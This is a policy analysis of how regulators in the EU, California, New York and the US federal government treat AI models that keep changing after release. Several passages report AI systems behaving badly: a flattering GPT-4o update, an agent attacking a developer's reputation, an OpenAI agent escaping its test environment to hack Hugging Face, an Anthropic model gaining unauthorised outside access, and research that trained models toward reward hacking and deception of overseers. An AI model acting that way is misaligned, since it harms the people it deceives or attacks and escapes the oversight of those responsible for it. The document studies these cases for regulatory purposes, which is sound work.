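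Supporters of these plans have a good argument in principle. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* points out that one-time validation is a poor fit for models that learn from new data. The approach is also spreading, and RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt it. But neither point shows that patients have been safer under the plans.

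### Applying the plan to general-purpose models

The FDA's plan depends on a narrow purpose and a right answer to test against. A radiologist can usually tell whether a feeding tube is in the correct place. A chatbot's users may want tax advice, a poem or an opinion on whether to leave a job, and the last has no reference standard. An agent such as MJ Rathbun also chooses many of its own tasks, so its maker could not list in advance every situation to test.

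In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It said these devices may introduce risks that traditional software does not (FDA, 2026). The usual method is to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the FDA warns that for these devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

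The paper suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, a device would first take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical settings. This is a sensible way to test broad ability, since medical schools do not examine students on every possible patient. But unlike a doctor, a device can be given new weights overnight after it qualifies, so the assessment would still need a rule for updates.

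Many such devices also run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company may have built and may change. The device maker cannot write a retraining protocol for a model it does not train. Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the maker's own. The discussion paper asks 26 questions, some of them about foundation models and agents, but it is not even draft guidance, as *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm an error could do, but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

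Some limits are useful even when there are no right answers. Nobody can say exactly how often a coding agent should ask a clarifying question, but a minimum rate of edits, set relative to the original Composer, would have caught Composer's drift towards asking too many. It is hard to know which quantities to limit. If OpenAI had written a plan for GPT-4o using the launch tests it had in April 2025, the flattering update would probably have passed, because none of those tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

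### Limiting how a model learns

The best reply to this objection is that a plan can limit the learning process instead of its outcome. The FDA's protocols already do this in part by specifying the data, the retraining method and the parts of the model that may change. The ventilator maker needed a new application because it departed from the agreed method, regardless of how well the retrained model performed.

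A plan for a chatbot could likewise state which user reactions may serve as rewards, how much weight each may have, and how far a new version's answers may differ from the assessed version's. For an agent, it could state which instruction files the agent may edit, what it may store in memory, and when the operator must restore an earlier state. An inspector could check all of these without deciding what the ideal answer to a user's question is.

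A plan that listed the permitted rewards would have worked better than outcome tests for GPT-4o. The separate reward based on thumbs-up data was new, so OpenAI would have needed a review before training on it, however good the later scores looked. The plan would also have given the uneasy expert testers a specific change to examine.

Process limits can still allow serious harm. Suppose a plan scores the change in a model's answers from 0 to 100 and allows an average of up to 5. A model that behaved completely differently towards 2% of users, and exactly as before towards everyone else, would average only 2. The model Williams and colleagues trained on a mixed population of simulated users behaved roughly like this. Rules on training data have a similar weakness, since in experiments on subliminal learning, preferences passed from one model to another through number sequences that looked harmless.

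A medical device maker can tolerate gaps in its process limits because it also tests the finished version against known diagnoses. A chatbot maker can run this kind of check only for some uses, such as solving mathematics problems or summarising a document with known contents. A plan for later changes would therefore work fairly well for a narrow product built on a general-purpose model, provided the supplier does not change the model without notice. For open-ended conversation, the maker would have to rely much more on process limits, and the training experiments suggest that researchers do not yet know enough about which changes cause harm to set those limits with confidence.

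## EU rules for general-purpose models

A device maker that builds on another company's general-purpose model cannot control how the supplier changes it. The EU AI Act places a separate set of duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and these have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission treats everything a company builds from one large pre-training run as a single model, and the duties continue throughout that model's life. The supplier does not need approval for its updates or a plan of future changes.

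### One model from pre-training onwards

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify models mainly by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to such advanced capabilities.

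Under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Any later development by the same provider, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The law firm Orrick reads this to mean that such work never produces a new model (*EU Commission*, 2025). On that reading, OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o more flattering to users, would not have created a new model without another large pre-training run, however much computing it used.

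Duties that depended only on placing the model on the market would miss every later update, so the guidelines spread them over the whole lifecycle:

- The provider keeps its technical documentation up to date, both for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Some open-source models are exempt.
- It applies a policy for complying with copyright law.
- It publishes a summary of the training content, and updates it in circumstances that a Commission template specifies.
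- If the model poses systemic risk, the provider assesses and reduces that risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

Some duties begin before there is a model to release. A company must estimate its training compute before it starts the large pre-training run. If it expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks.

The broad definition can also give providers more time to comply. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), and the guidelines apply that grace period to the model's whole lifecycle. If OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2026, the update would be part of the 2024 model and have the same 2027 deadline.

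### The rule the Commission dropped

The European Commission first proposed, in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025), that a company could turn its own model into a new one by modifying it heavily enough. The threshold was about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP of additional training for the ordinary duties and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. Above the higher threshold, the draft presumed a significant change in risk. The same thresholds would have applied to outsiders who modified the model.

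The final guidelines kept a compute rule for outsiders but removed it for original providers, without giving an explicit reason. The closest to a reason is a fair remark in paragraph 23 that developers work in repeated, interlinked steps, such as merging the weights of several models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under the draft, a company that retrained its model every few hours would have had to keep a running total of compute and decide which checkpoint had made it a new model.

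However, the final text does not give regulators a definite point at which a heavily retrained model needs its own documentation and risk assessment, as the draft would have. A company could spend more on post-training than it had spent on pre-training, and the result would still count as the same model. Whether the company must then carry out a full reassessment depends on the continuing duties, which are much less precise than a numerical threshold.

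### When an outsider becomes the provider

Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The European Commission says on its question-and-answer page that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. The new provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the new provider must also assess and reduce that risk.

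The guidelines are less rigid than the web page. Their test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of such a change. A regulator could argue that a small but dangerous modification meets this test. A change in the model's propensities is not listed, so it would have to count as a change in systemic risk.

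Composer 2.5 probably passes the threshold easily, since Cursor's own training of Moonshot's base model accounts for 85% of the computing used to make it. If Cursor counts computing roughly as the Commission does, its modification used about 5.7 times as much as the original model (85 ÷ 15), or 17 times the threshold. The final guidelines count code as text and omit the draft's example of a code-only model that might fall outside the rules. This would weaken any argument by Cursor that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose.

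If Cursor is a provider, the checkpoints it produces every five hours, 144 a month, presumably all belong to one model, so nobody has to decide which of them is a release. But the guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, which Moonshot carried out here, and they do not explain how to apply that to a company that took over partway through.

A company that modifies someone else's model often does not know how much compute was used to train the original. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. This can be much stricter than the usual threshold, which for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as high. A supplier that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make customers who modify its model more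 likely to count as providers.

The guidelines also leave open whether small modifications are counted together. If a company retrained someone else's model every week, using 0.5% of the original compute each time, the total would pass a third of the original compute in week 67, though no single week would come near it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a supplier's online service, it may also be unclear which of them is modifying it. The guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights.

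### A worked comparison of compute and behaviour

The one-third rule assumes that a modification of that size will change a model significantly, but a much smaller modification may also change how a model behaves. For example, Jose and Stastny made Llama-3.3-70B more misaligned by training it on 56,000 documents about reward hacking.

For an ordinary large language model, the guidelines approximate training compute as:

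C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training. Applying this to the experiment requires several assumptions:

- The model has 70 billion parameters, and its original training used 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figure Meta gives for it.
- The documents averaged 1,000 tokens each, and the model read each one once.
- The researchers trained all the weights. Training a small adapter would have used less compute.
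- The calculation leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed, because the comparison runs without the documents had it too. It also leaves out Meta's own post-training, which would only raise the threshold.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the documents | 56 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |

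The training that changed the model's behaviour used about one 89,000th of the threshold. Even if the assumptions behind this estimate were far off, with each document ten times as long and the model reading them all ten times, the run would still be almost 900 times too small. The number of parameters doesn't affect the ratio because it appears on both sides.

Tice and colleagues provide a second comparison that needs fewer assumptions. They got most of their improvement from documents added during the last 1% of base training. An outsider who did the same would use about one thirty-third of the threshold. (The models themselves were small enough to fall below the usual criterion for a general-purpose model, and OpenAI found a much weaker effect in a more commercial setting.)

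Practising lawyers have noticed the same gap. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that institutions have quickly and materially changed the capabilities of open models by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original compute.

Compute is still a useful measure because a company can estimate it before training and a regulator can check it from records, whereas two experts may disagree about whether a model has become more deceptive. It is also a reasonable guide to how much new data a company used, which is the concern of the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It is a very poor proxy for changes in a model's dispositions. An agent such as MJ Rathbun changes through its notes and instructions, which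 uses no training compute, so those changes could never take the person running it over the threshold.

The Commission's justification for the rule also looks weak here. The Commission reasons that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change systemic risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. But Meta could hardly have predicted that Jose and Stastny's documents would backfire.

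### What triggers a new risk assessment

For original providers, the details of continuing risk assessment come from a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their systemic-risk duties. Its lead drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would need to follow its systemic-risk section. A company that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

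The code includes both full risk assessments and lighter evaluations. The company runs the lighter evaluations, which may be automated, throughout a model's life at trigger points it chooses and justifies in advance. It can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing a model uses while answering) or affordances (what its surroundings let it do, such as the tools it can use). Cursor could not run a full risk assessment every five hours, but a company with a similar cycle could run an automated evaluation at every tenth checkpoint.

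The heavier check is a full risk assessment. A company must complete one before it first releases the model, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Measure 7.6 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives examples:

- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
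- People start to use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New findings suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.
- A condition arises that the company had itself named as one that would invalidate its case.

Because the list includes propensities, a gradual change in a model's dispositions can trigger a reassessment even if its compute, tools and abilities stay the same. This is a clear improvement on the one-third rule, but it applies only when the change is material and the company has reason to know about it.

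Whether a series of small updates triggers a reassessment can depend on what the company wrote in its own documents. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 1% of tests when the company first assesses it, and each monthly update adds 0.25 percentage points. No single update looks material. But the code also requires the company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would fail. If the company wrote "a rate above 3%", the ninth update would trigger a reassessment by raising the rate to 3.25%. Without a specific condition like this, the company could treat every update as immaterial.

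As a backstop, a company must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It doesn't have to do so if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, or if certain other exceptions apply. In the example, the office would learn of the 2.5% rate after the sixth update.

The timing of a reassessment depends on whether the company meant to change the model. If a deliberate change triggers the reassessment, the company must finish it before releasing that change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" time after finding out about the trigger. Retraining on user feedback is hard to classify because the company retrains the model on purpose but may not intend or expect the shift in behaviour. The sensible reading is that retraining is a deliberate change, and that the company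 should assess it before release if it has grounds to expect a material shift. In April 2025, OpenAI had no clear expectation of such a shift, though a few testers were uneasy.

Flattery might not fall under the code in any case, because the code concerns systemic risk, which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Flattery on ChatGPT reached an enormous number of people, but Williams and colleagues showed that a much weaker model, with 8 billion parameters, can flatter too. A provider could therefore argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Deception that helps a highly capable agent evade its supervisors would fit the definition much better.

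The code covers some changes made outside the model's weights. A company's report must include the system prompt, and its assessment must consider the software that others will foreseeably build the model into. But signatories are responsible only for their models, not for each customer's system. A provider might have to reassess its model after offering a new tool to everyone, but almost certainly not after one user adds a file that gives the model a combative personality.

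### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission does not appear to have revised its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) in 2026. The last firm evidence is from May 2026, when the guidelines' page still carried the July 2025 text. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the duties for general-purpose models.

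The AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks with companies as the preferred first step.

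The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December, though *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September a Commission spokesperson raised the possibility of recalls.

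The hardest cases so far involve models in testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating both companies. Both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google has since disclosed a similar incident with a Gemini model.

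Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the Act applies to these tests, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But if a company was testing a new version of a model it had already released, the two versions count as the same model under paragraph 23 of the guidelines, and that model is already on the market. The Commission could then argue that the exclusion does not apply.

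If the company was testing a newly pre-trained model, the exemption is a stronger defence. The Commission could still cite the duty to notify it before training ends, and a recital stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a recital cannot override the Act's definition, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. The legal consequences of an escape from a test environment could therefore depend on whether the company had previously released something from the same pre-training run.

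## US rules tied to a model's release

California and New York regulate the most advanced AI models mainly by requiring their developers to publish information. The EU's guidelines cover a model throughout its life, but these states require their main public disclosure at release, when a company supplies outsiders with a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Neither state defines "substantially modified". The federal government has also arranged to see some models before release, on terms it has kept secret.

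### Which models and releases the state laws cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amended version in March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

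SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, has almost the same definition. Both states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, along with the original training run.

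Small updates can therefore add up. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 5 × 10²³ on an update each week. After n updates, the total is:

8 × 10²⁵ + n × 5 × 10²³

The 41st update takes the total above 10²⁶ operations and makes the model a frontier model, although that update is no larger than the others. A company that planned from the start to pass this threshold may have had duties earlier, because a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has begun training and intends to use that much computing power.

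The developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power itself, so a business that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers either. Neither law would have applied to the person who ran the agent MJ Rathbun, whatever its personality file contained.

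Under both laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or combine it with other software. Use by the developer's own staff does not count as deployment. Giving the model to outsiders primarily to develop or evaluate it, such as sending it to a testing laboratory, does not count either.

The exception for development is harder to apply when customers' use is also part of the training. A company that trains this way, as Cursor does with Composer, could claim that it supplies every checkpoint partly to develop the model. The claim would probably fail, since customers want a working coding tool and the company supplies one. An A/B test is harder to decide, because the company runs it to evaluate a new version while the people in the test are just using the product.

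### Each company decides what is substantial

A large frontier developer, one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million the previous year, must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. New York's law requires this description "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified versions of their models but need not publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what standard they use.

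A large developer has to follow the rule it writes. In New York, violating the framework can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. This gives companies a reason to write vague rules, which are harder to break. Companies can also revise their rules. They must publish material revisions within 30 days with a justification, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define a material modification of the framework either. A company that shipped weekly updates could release four under a looser rule before it had to publish the change.

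A bill that the New York State Senate (2026) received in May would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would report whether the company had followed its framework and where the framework needed more detail, which could expose a vague rule on updates. In a narrower review, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover the definition of "deploy", and "substantially modified" is undefined.

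The disclosure, called a transparency report, is fairly short. It gives the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions, the supported languages and types of output, and a way to contact the company. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot's flattery would rarely meet that definition, so even if OpenAI had written a report for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the report would not have had to mention flattery.

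### Duties that continue after release

Several duties apply whether or not the company releases anything new. The first, second and last rows of this table concern only large developers.

| Duty | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
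| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Warn an authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| File a disclosure statement | No such duty | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, then at least every two years |

New York's disclosure statement applies even to a model still in development. But it covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company renews it early only when this information materially changes or ownership of the model changes. An update to the model would not require a new statement.

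The incident reports have more to do with behaviour. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories in this way, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The fourth kind doesn't require harm. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

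This definition is the closest either law comes to directly regulating deception by a model, and it applies before release as well as after. But it is narrow, and the escape of the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face would not have met it by itself. OpenAI would also have had to find that the agent had deceived the company in a way that met the other conditions.

### The federal framework for early access

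President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides.
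3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days thus end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. California law would probably not treat giving the government access for testing as deployment, but it probably would if a power company received the model to find flaws in the company's own software. The developer might therefore have to provide a transparency report before the public could use the model.

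The order calls the framework voluntary and says that it authorises no mandatory licensing. It mentions models "under development" and "new AI models" but does not discuss updates. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing to obtain it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, still listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

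There is therefore no public answer to whether a developer must resubmit a model after retraining it. A benchmark could make repeat checks practical, because the government could run it on any version. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the benchmark the scaffolding that a workable mandatory system would need. But the benchmark measures cyber ability, so a model's score might not change if an update made it more deceptive without making it better at hacking.

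### The withdrawal of Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos. The government had banned foreigners from using Fable, and the controls forced both models out of public access. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

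The apparent cause was Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and complained that acting after release disrupted customers everywhere. The most forceful federal action on AI models that year was thus a response to new information about a model already in use. The voluntary framework, as the order describes it, has no step for responding to such information after release.

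The legal basis was also doubtful. A Harvard Law Review essay calls the export rules a strained fit. One theory treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, but the Commerce Department holds that potential access to outputs that do not yet exist is not a release of technology. The department could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

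Conner calls the overall result a de facto licensing system, and argues this in more detail in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to a licence, but two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In Conner's view, the government now sets the standards, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model, and the export controls implicitly threaten any company that refuses.

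Just Security, by contrast, argues that the order creates no licence and that the administration could not lawfully require one without authority from Congress. Both views can be right, because a company may follow a request that no court would enforce. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public. Whether it describes the whole system is less certain, since the evidence is the treatment of two companies within a few weeks, and the Center for American Progress is a strong critic of the administration. Neither case shows whether a developer needs approval to update a model whose release the government has already allowed.

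### Use inside the company before release

A company can use a model internally for months before the public has access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this can be riskier than public use. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which have not learned to refuse requests. An internal model may also be able to read private code, change experimental software and start training runs, so it can help shape later models.

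Kwon and Casper find three gaps in how US and EU rules treat this kind of use: unclear scope, compliance checks at fixed points for systems that keep changing, and "information asymmetries that subvert regulatory awareness and oversight".

SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also review its risk assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". But SB 53 does not define "extensively", and neither does the RAISE Act. A company could let ten researchers try a model, then a hundred engineers, then connect it to most of its code, with no agreed point at which the review is due.

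The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the government request a developer's code, training data and weights, and would prohibit developers that did not comply from deploying models. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition would not apply to a model the developer kept in-house.

To illustrate the second gap, Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company classed every daily change as immaterial, it would have had no duty to disclose anything in between. SB 53's quarterly summaries limit how long such changes can go unreported. However, the duty is to summarise "any assessment", so a company that has not reassessed the system may have little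 new to report.

Kwon and Casper expect internal systems to change faster than public ones because customers want stable versions. Composer, with its five-hour cycle, is a counterexample. The second gap is therefore just as relevant to public products that developers retrain on data from their users.

The last gap is that a regulator cannot independently discover which models a company uses internally or what they can do, whereas a public product generates complaints, press coverage and outside research. Under SB 53, California receives summaries rather than the underlying test results, has no independent way to verify them, and keeps no register of the companies covered. The law does protect employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks when they report concerns, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. New York has a register, which would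 identify developers but not their internal models, and it has no equivalent protection for employees.

### A company that ships an update every week

The state laws differ greatly in how they would treat a large developer's weekly updates to a frontier model already in public use.

| Event | Duty |
|---|---|
| A routine update that the company's framework does not class as substantial | No new transparency report |
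| An update that the framework does class as substantial | A transparency report by the time of release |
| A new version that only staff use | No public report, but any assessment of catastrophic risk goes into the next confidential summary |
| A rewritten system prompt with the same weights | Probably none |
| A version that deceives the company to evade monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | An incident report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York |

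With weekly updates, the company could publish anywhere from zero to 52 transparency reports a year, depending on its own rule for when one is required. If the rule counted only newly trained base models, a year of updates might require no reports. If it counted any measurable rise in dangerous capabilities since the last published report, a series of small gains would eventually require one. A rule that compared each version only with the previous week's could miss the same gains, as with the hiring tool whose fairness ratio fell a little every month.

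Duties set by the calendar would stay the same however often the company shipped updates. Each year it would review its framework once and, on the usual schedule, send four summaries about internal use, with 13 public updates between summaries. The time allowed for reporting incidents matters more when updates are weekly. If the company discovered an incident on the day of an update, it could ship two more updates before California's 15-day deadline, but none before New York's 72-hour deadline.

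The federal framework would be harder to apply to weekly updates. If the company gave the government 30 days with every version, four or five versions would be under review at any time, and each would reach users a month late. A company could tolerate that delay if it prepared its updates in advance, but not if it trained each version on users' reactions to the last, as Cursor does. The framework may exempt routine updates for this reason, but outsiders can't tell without the text.

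### The case for a release trigger, and against it

Customers, journalists and competitors notice when a company launches a model, and anyone can check its website for the transparency report. California's legislature evidently values this kind of checking, since it told the Department of Technology to prefer definitions of a frontier model that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. Reporting also takes little extra work. A company can include the required information in the system card it already publishes, and if it launches two models a year, it may need only two reports.

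Another advantage of checking a model before release is that no customer depends on it yet, so a delay is much less disruptive than a sudden withdrawal like that of Fable. For models with public weights, release may also be the last chance for a check to prevent harm. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, cannot take back Inkling's weights from everyone who has downloaded them.

But these advantages apply mainly to a model's first release. An outsider can see that a company has published no report on last week's update, but usually cannot test whether the update was substantial enough to need one. This gap is also part of the reason reporting takes little work, since a company that reported on every meaningful change would have much more to write. Tying reports to releases and substantial updates also gives companies a reason to describe changes as minor, or to keep their strongest models for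 internal use, where the public disclosure rules do not apply.

A rule triggered by release also does little to address behaviour that develops later. Composer began to put off risky edits during live retraining, and the jailbreak report on Fable came after the model was public. A better launch-day report would not have described either problem unless the company had foreseen it.

The balance therefore depends on whether the developer keeps control of the model. If it publishes the weights, a check before release is worth a long delay, because later duties on the developer won't affect copies that others have already downloaded. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still correct mistakes, as OpenAI did by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. When a hosted model changes every week, the launch report is useful background, but most of the protection has to come from duties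 that apply while the model is in use.

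## EU product liability and the maker's continuing control

A company that files every report California requires can owe nothing under SB 53 to a person its model injures. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, covers compensation for such injuries. Under the directive, a maker's liability for a defect that develops after release depends largely on whether the maker still controlled the product.

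As first printed, the directive applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December, so the directive also covers products placed on the market on the 9th.

### Which products and injuries count

An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

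Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally

Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves qualify for compensation under EU product liability law. An applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool would therefore need to claim under another law, as would Scott Shambaugh, whose reputation the agent MJ Rathbun attacked. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules.

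It is less clear how the directive treats harm caused by a chatbot's words, because it excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, calls this contentious and gives the example of someone with a fever who asks a chatbot on a phone for medical advice. The phone's maker would not be liable. The chatbot's maker is more likely to be, because the chatbot produces its advice by running software, and recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". A claim against the chatbot's maker looks reasonable, but no court has yet ruled on one under the new law.

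### How learning bears on a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Under Article 7, courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. That ability is not in itself a defect. But under recital 32, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm, so the maker would not avoid liability by showing that nobody programmed it.

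Courts normally assess a product as of its release, but if the maker keeps control afterwards, they assess it as of the date that control ended. A company that hosts a chatbot may still control it when the injury happens. The article does not give a date for that situation, but the date of the injury seems the most sensible choice.

When deciding whether a product was defective, a court may take into account a recall or similar safety measure, but it may not presume a defect from that alone. If someone had claimed under these rules over the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's decision to withdraw it would have been useful evidence, but the claimant would still have had to show that the version was unsafe.

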